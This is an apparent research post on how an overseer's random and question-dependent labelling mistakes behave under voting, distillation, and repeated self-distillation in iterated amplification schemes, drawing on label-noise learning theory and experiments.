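Mixing model families helped only a little. When claims were judged from the models' internal activations instead of their written answers, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate at which both models in a pair accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, that rate rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes. This is consistent with a formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) for the variance of the average of N correlated votes, which implies that N votes with correlation ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.4, nine votes are worth 2.1 independent votes, and no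 number of votes is worth more than 2.5.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions in a Colombian law benchmark, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Choosing voters that differ from one another can reduce errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared unusually diverse groups of models with other equally capable groups, and the diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The improvement was often small. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per hundred questions. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam,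 diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per hundred but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they more often failed to reach a majority. That trade-off suits an overseer producing training labels, because it can leave questions without a majority out of the training set. If it leaves out too many hard questions, though, the next model won't learn to answer them.

### Questions the model usually gets wrong

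Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that voting makes matters worse on any question where the model fails more often than not. For example, a model that fails 80% of the time on one question in 80, and never on the rest, has an overall error rate of 1%. Three-way voting raises its failure rate on the difficult questions to about 90%, and its overall error rate to 1.12%. An overseer who knew only the 1% average would have expected voting to reduce errors by a factor of about 34.

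Christiano's scheme avoids this by definition. He defines the failure probability as the chance of drawing a bad agent, and a good agent must behave acceptably on every input. He leaves failures that depend on the input to a separate procedure, security amplification, which breaks a question into pieces small enough that no single agent sees an input that could mislead it. Shah accepted the distinction but asked why an agent would turn bad at random, regardless of the question it received. Shah's doubt seems justified for ordinary mistakes of fact or reasoning, since some questions are harder than others.

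In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. According to *Prize for probable problems*, $3,000 went to Eric Langlois for arguing that security amplification doesn't make the whole system safe just by limiting each agent to a small piece of the input. He argued that a system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably carry out almost any computation, so a harmful input might still control the whole system even if no single agent sees enough to be misled.

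### Errors that every helper inherits

Another response to the contest concerned errors over several rounds. If a sound agent can recognise an error, voting will almost certainly remove it. But a mistake that nobody notices passes through training into every helper in the next round. The helpers then agree on the wrong answer, or outvote the occasional copy that gets it right, and their answers train the next model. For such a mistake r is close to 1, and adding more copies does not help. Christiano had listed errors that amplification makes worse among the problems that might cause his approach to fail. This response was not among the winners, but later measurements of shared mistakes have made its central point more credible.

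A reply in the same discussion was that the overseer could have helpers solve a problem in several ways and treat disagreement as a warning. Suppose every copy gets 84 × 19 wrong in the same way. Three copies that split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 will all give the same wrong total. A fourth could avoid the faulty product by calculating 384 × 20 − 384 = 7,680 − 384 = 7,296. The overseer may not know which total is right, but can investigate the disagreement instead of using the majority answer as a label.

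Checks for contradictions use the same idea. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims so that exactly one of each pair was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, which reveals an error even if nobody knows which claim is true. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. The check missed the rest because both models also rejected the paired true claim. Training could make such checks less useful, because a model can learn to answer paired claims consistently while still being wrong.

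Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activations to pick out false claims among those that two models accepted. The detector ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time on the kinds of data it had trained on, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The lower figures are probably the better guide to iterated amplification, which moves on to new and harder questions every round.

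## What does one round of distillation do to random mistakes?

Distillation can remove random mistakes without any voting or checking of labels, because the student doesn't learn each label separately. Suppose an overseer marks steps in proofs as valid or invalid and gets a random 20% of them wrong. If 25 steps in the training set are so similar that the student has to label them all the same way, it fits the training data best by giving them the majority label. That label is wrong only if the overseer mislabeled at least 13 of the 25 steps, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,700. The student therefore becomes far more accurate than the overseer.

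The effect resembles taking a vote among helpers, except that it combines answers to different questions. It needs no extra calls to the model, but it works only if similar questions have the same answer and the mistakes on them are independent.

A student can learn from noisier labels when a question has many possible answers. If there are 100 possible answers and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other 99, the correct answer remains the most common label until the noise rate reaches 99%. In Christiano's example, combining ten decisions in each of two rounds raised the failure rate to 63%. A student could still learn the right answers at that rate if the wrong labels were scattered across many answers, but not if nearly all of them were the same wrong answer.

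The student's error rate also depends on how it chooses its answers. Training with the usual logarithmic loss teaches a student how often each label occurs, so in the proof example it would give the correct verdict a probability of 80%. If it always reports the more likely verdict, the overseer's random mistakes disappear. If it draws a verdict at random with those probabilities, as language models often do, it errs 20% of the time, as often as the overseer did. A majority vote among several draws would remove most of these errors.

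### Lenient and strict overseers

Mistakes cancel less neatly if the overseer makes one kind more often than the other. Let a be the chance that she marks a good answer as bad, and b the chance that she marks a bad answer as good. (In the earlier recursion, a stood for the new errors in each round.) Let p be the true probability that an answer is good, given everything the student can see. The overseer's label is "good" if the answer is good and she gets it right, or if it is bad and she gets it wrong, so the probability of that label is

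(1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b) × p

A student with enough data learns this noisy probability instead of p, and says "good" when it exceeds one half. As long as a + b is below 1, that happens when

p > (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b)

If both rates equal e, and e is below one half, the right-hand side is (1/2 − e)/(1 − 2e), which equals one half, so the student makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels. But if a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.4/0.6, so the student outputs "good" only when the true probability exceeds two thirds.

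| True probability that the answer is good | Probability that the label is "good" | Student's verdict | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | Bad | Bad |
| 40% | 34% | Bad | Bad |
| 60% | 46% | Bad | Good |
| 70% | 52% | Good | Good |
| 100% | 70% | Good | Good |

The student answers clear-cut questions correctly whenever a and b are both below one half. It gives the less likely answer on borderline questions, which in this example are those with a true probability between 50% and 67%. When the true probability is 60%, the student is wrong 60% of the time when it could have been wrong only 40% of the time, and more data from the same overseer won't help. The lenient proof-checker described earlier, who passes 20% of invalid steps and rejects 2% of valid ones, would produce a student that accepts any step with more than a 38% chance of being valid. Developers who know the two error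 rates can correct for them in training, but an overseer seldom knows exactly how lenient she is.

### The price in data

Even symmetric noise makes the right rule harder to find. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed a learner that chooses from a finite list of rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Each label is wrong independently with probability e. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate e, because only the overseer's mistakes contradict it. A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of questions disagrees at the rate

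d × (1 − e) + (1 − d) × e = e + d × (1 − 2e)

Noise therefore shrinks the gap between the two rules from d to d × (1 − 2e). With 40% noise, a rule that is wrong on one question in ten disagrees with 42% of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 40%. Random variation in a measured rate falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

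| Noise rate e | Data needed, relative to almost clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

The learner doesn't have to know the noise rate e in advance. If the correct rule is on its list, the lowest disagreement rate of any rule is a good estimate of e, and Angluin and Laird showed that making this estimate requires little extra data.

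Having enough data doesn't guarantee that the learner can find the rule in a reasonable time. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable even for very simple kinds of rule. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, identified a large class of learners that avoid this problem. They use estimates of how often something is true across a large sample, which can be corrected for noise, and never rely on individual examples. Kearns found that nearly every kind of rule then known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels could be learned this way. A notable exception was parity, which is whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. Changing any one of those bits reverses the answer, so two nearly identical questions can have opposite labels.

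In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) deliberately randomised training labels, a technique for protecting privacy, and tested the resulting models on new, correctly labelled examples. Their experiments show both how much a student can gain and how it can fall short.

| Task | Training labels that were correct | Student's accuracy |
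|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 35% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, images in 10 classes | 57% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100, images in 100 classes, more noise | 46% | 45% |
| CIFAR-100, less noise | 68% | 56% |

The 35% figure follows from the formula used to randomise the labels, which spread the wrong labels evenly over the other three topics. Each wrong topic therefore received only about 22% of the labels, and the right one was still the most common. Both image datasets had 45,000 training examples, or about 4,500 per class in CIFAR-10 but only 450 in CIFAR-100. With only 450 per class, the student was no more accurate than its labels, and when the labels had less noise it was clearly less accurate than they were. Part of that shortfall would remain even with perfect labels, because CIFAR-100 is also a harder task.

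### Memorising the wrong answers

A student that learns every label separately can't average out random mistakes. Deep networks can learn this way. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that they can reach near-perfect accuracy on training sets with heavily corrupted labels. Yet experiments from 2017 and 2018 found that networks could memorise wrong labels and still do well on new examples. Researchers have since looked inside small networks to see how they do both.

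In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong sums. They tracked the first digit of each answer. Early in training, the model gave the correct digit for almost all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. Later it memorised the wrong labels, but its accuracy on new sums stayed nearly perfect. Even then, the researchers could read the correct digit from an intermediate layer for about half the mislabelled sums, before the final layers replaced it with the memorised one.

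Memorisation of this kind does little harm if the model is never asked those questions again. But iterated amplification might well repeat them, since overseers reuse simple subquestions. A model that has memorised 84 × 19 as 1,586 instead of 1,596 may multiply every other pair of numbers correctly and still get each problem that needs that product wrong. If the overseer labelled common subquestions several times, instead of reusing one label, the student could average the labels.

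Stopping training early would have worked well for the addition model, but it does not always work. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained simpler networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, and the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones. Liu and Lu found the same order in a test on handwritten digits, and they think it may be common when every training step uses the whole dataset.

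They also raised the share of wrong labels to 80%. The networks then answered new sums poorly, but their weights still contained the correct rule. Keeping only the strongest periodic component of each artificial neuron brought accuracy on new sums close to 100%. This method relied on knowing what a solution to modular addition looks like, and a more general method recovered less. The networks had therefore averaged out errors internally, but their answers did not reflect this, and ordinary distillation passes on only the answers.

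Larger models are not consistently better or worse at this. In Liu and Lu's experiments, once networks were big enough to fit every wrong label, making them even bigger tended to improve their answers to new questions if the training settings were suitable. But when Das and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-100 with 46% of labels correct, a larger network reached 38% accuracy and a smaller one reached 45%, which they attribute to the larger network overfitting the noise. Regularisation penalises large weights, and making it stronger limits memorisation, so a developer with a noisy overseer has reason to tune the penalty carefully.

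### A loss that gives mistakes too much weight

Random noise can also cause large errors in a student that has unlimited data and no capacity to memorise. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) restate their 2010 theorem about learners that add up weighted clues, such as AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into one classifier. The theorem covers a family of convex losses that includes AdaBoost's loss and the standard logistic loss. For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and 50%, there is a problem with only three distinct examples where a perfect rule exists, but the learner that minimises the loss on noisy labels is wrong half the time.

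*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) uses a version of the problem with 21 clues, each pointing to one of two answers, where the majority is always right. In some examples all 21 clues agree, while in others only 11 point to the right answer. If 10% of the labels are randomly flipped, the ideal student would be 90% confident on both kinds of example. But a student that adds up weighted clues becomes more confident as more of them agree, so a wrong label on an easy example incurs a very large loss. To reduce that loss, the student shifts its weights and starts getting harder examples wrong.

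A loss that is immune to the noise may do no better. The "unhinged" loss, which falls linearly as the student grows more confident in the given label, produces the same rule with or without symmetric noise when the weights have a fixed maximum size. Long and Servedio found another three-example problem on which that rule is wrong half the time even with clean labels, though they note that the loss often does reasonably well on natural data. According to a summary quoted in *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), the 2010 result applies only to linear rules like these weighted sums. A more flexible network can learn to be equally confident on easy and hard examples, but that flexibility also lets it memorise.

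### When a student provably beats its teacher

If a model has learned some of the overseer's random mistakes, training a second model on its answers can remove them. Das and Sanghavi (2023) proved this in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* for a case where the teacher is a model trained on noisy labels. The student has the same architecture and learns from the teacher's probabilities, without seeing the original labels.

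The theorem concerns two equally common classes, with a fraction of the labels in each flipped at random. It assumes unlimited data, and that any two examples in the same class are equally similar while examples from different classes have nothing in common. For one regularisation setting, it applies to noise rates between 37.5% and 46.1%. At 40% noise, the teacher is right on 60% of examples and the student is right on all of them. With less noise, the teacher may already be perfect, and with too much, the student does no better than the teacher.

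The student succeeds because the teacher's probabilities are less wrong than the labels. Suppose the overseer marked a valid step as invalid. Similar steps with correct labels pull the teacher's estimate that the step is valid up from 0% to, say, 45%. That is still below 50%, but it misleads the student much less than the original label would. The student then pools the teacher's estimates for similar steps, which raises its own estimate above 50%. The tradeoff is that the student becomes less confident about correctly labeled examples.

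The gains were smaller on real images. Das and Sanghavi trained only the final layer of an existing image network, using Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 classes. The student's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher than its teacher's with 10% random label noise and 8.5 points higher with 50%. The gain at 50% noise was 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 points on a set of food photographs. With clean labels, the students did very slightly worse than their teachers.

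Some of this benefit may be available without a second model. Das and Sanghavi showed that self-distillation in linear regression makes the student less sensitive to noise but biases its estimates, much as stronger regularisation does. They found that the best self-distillation beats the best regularisation on some problems and does no better on others.

When there are only two possible answers, averaging doesn't help if most labels are wrong. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that, in a similar idealised setting, mixing the teacher's hard labels with a first student's probabilities can produce a perfect second student at any noise rate below 50%. Above 50%, a student trained only on the teacher's answers gets every example wrong, even those the teacher labelled correctly.

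The teacher's own probabilities aren't always the best training targets. In a simplified model of two noisy clusters, *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) found that the most useful targets were more extreme than the model's own predictions. Das and colleagues use the most extreme targets, hard labels, which keep only the model's most likely answer to each question. They proved that retraining a model on its own hard labels improves accuracy when classes are well separated, the noise rate e is close to 50%, and the number of examples lies in a certain range. Ignoring constants and a logarithm, that range runs from d/(1 − 2e)² to d²/(1 − 2e)², where d is the number of features. They also proved that any learner in their setting needs at least about d/(1 − 2e)² examples, so it can't avoid the increase in examples that Angluin and Laird found noise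 requires.

In a small simulation with 300 examples, 50 features and 40% noise, the benefit of retraining depended on how far apart the classes were. Retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were far apart. When they were closer together, the first model reached only 68%, and retraining did not improve it.

In practice, retraining worked better when it used only examples where the model's answer matched the given label. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 57% correct labels, this kept about 55% of the examples, 93% of which were correctly labelled. Accuracy on new images rose from 79% to 83%, compared with 81% when retraining on all the model's answers. On the news articles, it rose from 69% to 81%. These experiments used a set of correctly labelled examples to choose training settings. An overseer of very hard tasks may not have such a set, but Das and colleagues report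 that retraining also helped without one.

Discarding every disagreement wastes information, because a confident model can be more reliable than the label. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the best way to combine the two in a simplified two-class problem. If the classes are equally common and a fraction e of labels are wrong, the odds in favour of a label are (1 − e)/e. The model therefore has to be more than 90% sure to overrule a label when 10% of labels are wrong, but only more than 60% sure when 40% are wrong. The method first corrects for the model having learned from that same label, which would otherwise count twice.

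Retraining also changes the kind of noise in the data. In these proofs, the overseer is equally likely to make a mistake on every question, but Das and colleagues point out that the first model errs mostly on questions near the boundary between classes. When that model labels data for another, neighbouring questions near the boundary can all get the same wrong label, so averaging over them no longer removes the mistake.

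## What happens when distillation is repeated on the same noisy labels?

If distilling once averages out some of an overseer's random mistakes, distilling again might remove more. A second model could train on the first model's answers, a third on the second's, and so on, with no new labels from the overseer. In both theory and experiments, this can work for a while. But repetition also weakens what the models learned from the correct labels, and in a long chain that loss can outweigh the gain.

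### Averaging labels among similar examples

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, derived a formula that captures both effects. Every model in their chain has the same architecture and trains on the same examples. The first model, t = 1, learns from the overseer's labels, and each later one learns from the probabilities that its predecessor gave to each label. Jeong and Chung assume that any two examples of the same class are equally similar, and more similar than two examples of different classes. They also use a linear approximation for the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities. For an example in the training set, the output of the t-th model is then

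p^t × (given label) + (q^t − p^t) × (class average) + (1 − q^t) × (uniform guess)

The given label is the overseer's label for that example, right or wrong. The class average is the mix of labels the overseer gave to all examples with the same true class. The uniform guess gives every label the same probability. Both p and q lie between 0 and 1, and q is larger.

Each distillation multiplies the difference between an example's label and its class average by p, and the difference between the class average and a uniform guess by q. Both differences shrink, but the first shrinks faster, so the labels of similar examples gradually outweigh the example's own. If examples of the same class were no more alike than examples of different classes, p and q would be equal and repetition would never help.

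The t-th model labels every example correctly if, in each class, the share of examples with the correct label exceeds the share with any particular wrong label by more than

1 / ((q/p)^t − 1)

This margin shrinks as t grows, so later models can tolerate more noise. One of Jeong and Chung's examples has ten classes of 100 examples each, with p about 0.495 and q about 0.664. The table shows what the formulas give if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes.

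| Model in the chain | Weight on given label | Weight on class average | Weight on uniform guess | Full accuracy up to a noise rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 17% | 34% | No noise tolerated |
| Third | 12% | 17% | 71% | 27% |
| Fifth | 3% | 10% | 87% | 63% |
| Tenth | 0.1% | 1.6% | 98.3% | 85% |

By the tenth model, less than 2% of the output depends on the labels. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, and consider one mislabelled example. The first model gives the overseer's wrong label a probability of 54% and the correct label 14%. The fifth gives them 12% and 15%, so the correct label is ahead. The tenth gives them 10.0% and 10.8%, and each of the other eight labels gets 9.9%. The tenth model would still be right if it always reported its most likely answer, but it would be right only about 11% of the time if it drew answers at random from these probabilities. Because the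 differences are so small, small imperfections in training could also change which label is most likely.

Training each later model on only the previous model's most likely answers would prevent this fading, but in this example it would also prevent the averaging. The first model's most likely answer to every training question is the label the overseer gave, so the second model would train on the same labels as the first, and every mistake in them would persist through any number of rounds.

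The noise limits in the table apply to questions in the training set. A new question has no label of its own to bias the answer, so under the same assumptions even the first model would answer it correctly, provided the correct label was the most common one in its class. In this theoretical model, the extra distillations therefore only correct memorised mistakes, which matter if an overseer reuses subquestions.

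### One distillation with two candidate labels

Jeong and Chung also found a way to get much of the benefit of repeated distillation from a single round. They take the first model's two most likely labels for each example, give each a probability of 50%, and train one student on the result. For a mislabelled example, the two labels are the overseer's wrong one and the correct one, as long as the correct label is the most common in its class. The student learns to prefer the correct label from the rest of the class, because every example in it has the correct label as one of its two.

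In the ten-class example, this student gets everything right at any noise rate below 90%. Training it also takes less compute than training a long chain, as Jeong and Chung stress in the paper's 2025 version, *Rethinking Self-Distillation*. But the method doesn't help an overseer who only marks steps as valid or invalid, because the two most likely labels would always be "valid" and "invalid".

They tested both approaches on CIFAR-100, using an existing image network and training only a final layer on randomly mislabelled images. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

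| Labels that were wrong | First model | Second model | Fourth model | Student trained on two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51.2% | 52.9% | 52.7% | 52.0% |
| 75% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% |
| 80% | 42.7% | 44.8% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| 85% | 35.3% | 38.3% | 38.4% | 42.2% |

The second model produced most of the chain's improvement, and the next two added at most half a percentage point. The student trained on two candidates was clearly better at the highest noise rates, but not at 70% noise.

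These gains are much smaller than the theory suggests. Jeong and Chung chose the strength of regularisation with a q/p ratio of about 2 in mind. At that ratio, the third model should get everything right with 70% noise, but in the experiment it reached only 52.7% accuracy. Real classes overlap far more than the theory allows. The average similarity between two images was 0.54 within a class and 0.45 across classes, and individual pairs varied by more than that difference.

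Repeated distillation lowered accuracy in a test on CIFAR-10 where one wrong label was twice as likely as each of the other wrong labels. With 85% noise, that label appeared on 17% of the images in a class, while the correct label appeared on only 15%. Accuracy fell from 24.4% for the first model to 22.0% for the second and 21.9% for the fourth. The formula would predict this drop, since averaging favours the most common label.

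### When should the chain stop?

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata studied longer chains of distillation in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*. The two classes in their data overlap, so even the best possible classifier would make some mistakes. For each number of distillations, they calculated the lowest error that any training settings could achieve.

The result depended on the amount of data. With 40% of labels wrong and at least ten examples per feature, three distillations reduced the error almost to that of a model trained on correct labels. With fewer than about one example for every five features, even ten distillations barely helped, because the first model was too inaccurate to correct the labels. The largest gains came between these two amounts of data, where the first model could correct some labels but could still improve a lot. Training on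 the most likely answers usually worked about as well as training on probabilities. The stall in the ten-class example is therefore not inevitable, and a first model with enough data for its size can't memorise every wrong label.

These are best cases, since the settings were chosen to minimise the true error. Takanami and colleagues found that repeating distillation indefinitely leads to random guessing if regularisation is extremely strong and data are scarce. For two equally common classes, this happens when the number of examples per feature is below Δ², where Δ is the variance within each class (below 1.44 if Δ is 1.2, for example). They derived this threshold with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that does not provide a rigorous proof.

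In one such chain, with one example per feature and 30% noise, the useful signal peaked within the first few distillations, while the uncertainty in the predictions kept rising. The paper therefore advises ending the chain of models when the signal peaks, which is different from stopping a single model's training early. In its calculations, this rule did almost as well as an exhaustive search over training settings.

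Repeated distillation can go wrong sooner when the classes differ in size. A linear classifier has weights, which respond to the features of an example, and a bias, which shifts every prediction towards one class. Regularisation shrinks the weights but not the bias. Over repeated distillations the bias grows relative to the weights, until the model puts most examples in the same class. If an overseer's training set contained many more valid proof steps than invalid ones, the model might come to accept almost any step. Takanami and colleagues found that holding the bias at the first model's value made the error approach the lowest achievable level instead of drifting away from it.

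They also tried a single distillation on photographs of cats and dogs, using features from a small image network and with 40% of the labels wrong. Distillation improved performance by about 5% with a moderate amount of data, and hardly at all with a lot. That fits their theory, but it doesn't test what happens in later rounds of distillation.

### What later models forget

Similar results hold when the answers are numbers instead of classes. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses a chain in which each model fits the smoothest curve it can through its predecessor's predictions, within a fixed error tolerance. Any such curve is a weighted sum of basic shapes. Each distillation shrinks all the weights, but those on more irregular shapes shrink faster. This removes random errors, which tend to make a curve jagged, but it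 also gradually removes fine detail from the true curve. Eventually the predictions become so small that a flat line at zero is within the tolerance, and every later model is the same flat line.

Mobahi and colleagues proved that the chain can't collapse in this way for at least

(L/E − 1) / κ

distillations. Here L is the typical size of the original labels, E is the typical error that the tolerance allows, and κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest of the numbers that determine how fast each shape fades. If L is 21 times E and κ is 5, the chain is safe for at least four distillations. A tighter tolerance makes the chain last longer, but with no tolerance at all every model would reproduce the original labels exactly, mistakes included.

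In a small example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the fit improved at first, then became too flat, and the chain collapsed after the fourth model. Mobahi and colleagues also ran chains of more than ten distillations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy rose and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell. Stopping a single model's training at the same training loss gave different test accuracy, so stopping early is not a substitute for distillation. They point out that the chain receives no new information about the task after the first model and can only change how much weight it puts on what that model learned.

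Repeated distillation can produce much larger gains when each model also learns from the original labels. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, studied chains in which each model learns from a weighted combination of the original labels and its predecessor's predictions. In linear regression with d input features, they found cases where several distillations reduced the avoidable error to as little as 1/d of the best single distillation's. On real regression tasks from a public repository, repeated distillation reduced error by up to 47%. The theoretical result requires using the weights at every step that make the final model most accurate, which developers would normally find by testing on held-out data.

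*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that the error never rises from one distillation to the next if each step gives the predictions the best possible weight. A weight of zero leaves the model unchanged, so the best choice can't be worse than stopping. The decline in the other chains therefore comes from how they were trained, particularly from continuing to replace the labels after this had stopped helping.

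### Fresh questions, old mistakes

In a chain of models trained on a fixed training set, every model sees the same questions. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) instead gave each new model fresh questions from the same source, with answers supplied by its predecessor. Only the first model's labels contained random errors. This setup is closer to iterated amplification, and the error still fell and then rose over successive models.

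Their simplest case is a linear model in which the answer depends on one strong pattern in the data. With twice as many features as examples and a pattern strength of 25, each distillation roughly halves the error due to noise and keeps 25/26 of what the model has learned about the pattern. If the noise in the original labels has the same variance as the correct answers, their formulas give the following squared errors, relative to a model that always gives the average answer.

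| Distillations after the first model | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 6 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 32% |

The first model is no better than one that ignores the question, but later models in the chain recover most of the pattern from its answers. After six distillations, little noise is left to remove, but further distillations keep removing signal. Weak patterns fade first, so a rule that applies only to a few unusual questions could disappear while the model still does well on average.

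Finding the best stopping point normally requires correct answers, but Wu and colleagues developed a method that estimates the error at each stage from the training data alone. The method is proven for linear regression, but it would need much more work before developers could rely on it for language models.

The improvement also depends on the student being unable to copy its teacher exactly. In the unregularised version of this model, a student with at least as many training examples as features reproduces its teacher perfectly, so every later student makes the same mistakes as the first model.

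### What the full loop would change

None of these chains includes an amplification step, so the questions never get harder, the overseer makes no new mistakes, and each new label depends on only one of the previous model's answers. Suppose distillation removes 80% of random mistakes, but in amplification the overseer combines ten sub-answers, and any wrong one makes the result wrong. The error gain is about 10 × 0.2 = 2, so errors still double each round while they are rare. Distillation would have to remove more than 90% of them to bring the gain below 1, and any signal it lost would add new errors.

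However, an overseer who stays involved also adds new information. Their correct answers to simple questions, and sound ways of combining them, could replace what a chain of models would otherwise lose. The slide towards uniform guesses therefore does not necessarily happen in the full loop. Experiments that repeatedly fine-tune language models are a better guide to what happens there.

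## Why do mistakes that depend on the question tend to persist?

Distillation removes random mistakes because the student averages over similar questions, and most of their labels are correct. If an overseer gets most questions of one kind wrong, most of the labels for that kind are wrong, so the student learns the mistake through the same averaging.

Suppose an overseer who checks proofs mislabels a random 10% of ordinary steps. She also marks as valid 70% of the steps that make a classic error, dividing both sides of an equation by an expression that might be zero. These steps make up 5% of the training set. The table shows the result for a student that can recognise such steps, has plenty of data and always reports the more likely verdict.

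| Kind of step | Share of steps | Overseer's error rate | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 10% | 0% |
| Faulty division | 5% | 70% | 100% |
| All steps | 100% | 13% | 5% |

The student is much more accurate than the overseer on average, but it accepts every faulty division. More data makes this outcome more certain. With five labelled examples of faulty division, most of the labels would be correct 16% of the time. With 25 examples, this falls to less than 2%.

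In the next round, the overseer uses copies of this student to check longer proofs, and they all accept faulty divisions. Even if the overseer improves, the mistake may remain. Suppose she now catches 70% of the faulty divisions she checks herself, but accepts the model's verdict on the ones she doesn't check. She would have to check more than 71% of the faulty divisions herself before most of their labels were correct.

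### Bounded noise

Let e(x) be the chance that the overseer gives question x the wrong label. The noise is called bounded, or Massart, noise if e(x) never exceeds some ceiling η below one half. The error rate can vary between questions in any way up to that ceiling, and the student doesn't need to know how it varies. If the overseer labelled any one question many times, most of the labels would be correct. The faulty divisions break this condition because their error rate is 70%.

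Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, proved that label noise does not change the best possible classifier if the error rate is below one half on every question and depends only on the question, not on its correct label. A student's excess error is how much worse it does than that classifier. Its excess error on correct labels is at most 1/(1 − 2η) times its excess error on noisy labels, where η is the highest error rate on any question. That factor is 5 when η is 40% and 10 when η is 45%. A second version of the bound accounts for the average noise and implies that a few questions with error rates near one half do little harm.

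The result doesn't hold for an overseer whose leniency varies with the question. The student's cut-off for answering "good" then also varies, so the student can give the answer that is less likely to be correct when the truth is uncertain.

Stricter standards of proof can also make the student reject valid steps. Suppose developers want to accept a step only if it is at least 90% likely to be valid. Where the overseer errs 30% of the time, she labels even a certainly valid step "valid" only 70% of the time, so a student that applies the 90% cut-off to her labels would reject it. The equivalent cut-off on her labels is 66% for those steps and 90% for steps where she never errs, so developers need to know e(x) to choose the right one.

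Menon and colleagues found a more favourable case, in which mistakes become rarer the further a question lies from the boundary between the two answers. They think this plausibly describes human annotators, who struggle most with borderline items. Under some further conditions, a student with enough noisy data can rank questions correctly from most to least likely to be valid. An existing algorithm, the Isotron, can learn this ranking efficiently without knowing the noise rates, if a weighted sum of features determines the true probabilities.

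### Two overseers who produce the same labels

Bounded noise is an assumption that the overseer's labels can't confirm. A second overseer might work in a setting where the divisor is never zero, so every division is valid, but wrongly reject 30% of them. Her training set would have the same statistics as the first overseer's, since 70% of the divisions are labeled "valid" in both. Any learning method would therefore produce the same student from either set, and that student must be wrong in one of the two settings.

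Assuming bounded noise implies that the labels came from the second overseer, because her error rate is below one half. That conclusion is wrong if they came from the first overseer. A larger dataset or a more capable student can't resolve the ambiguity from the labels alone. The student needs other information, such as a few trusted answers, or a reason to think that these divisions resemble other steps whose labels are correct.

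### Finding the rule in a reasonable time

Even if the noise is bounded, finding the best classifier may take too long. Most research on this problem concerns halfspaces, rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Efficient algorithms for halfspaces with purely random noise have existed since the 1990s. But if an adversary can choose which labels to corrupt, even doing slightly better than guessing is computationally intractable.

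Bounded noise lies between these extremes. We can picture an adversary who controls each label with probability η and can choose to leave it correct. In 1988, the computer scientist Robert Sloan asked whether efficient learning was possible in this case. Three decades later, nobody had an efficient method that guaranteed even a 49% error rate when η was 1%.

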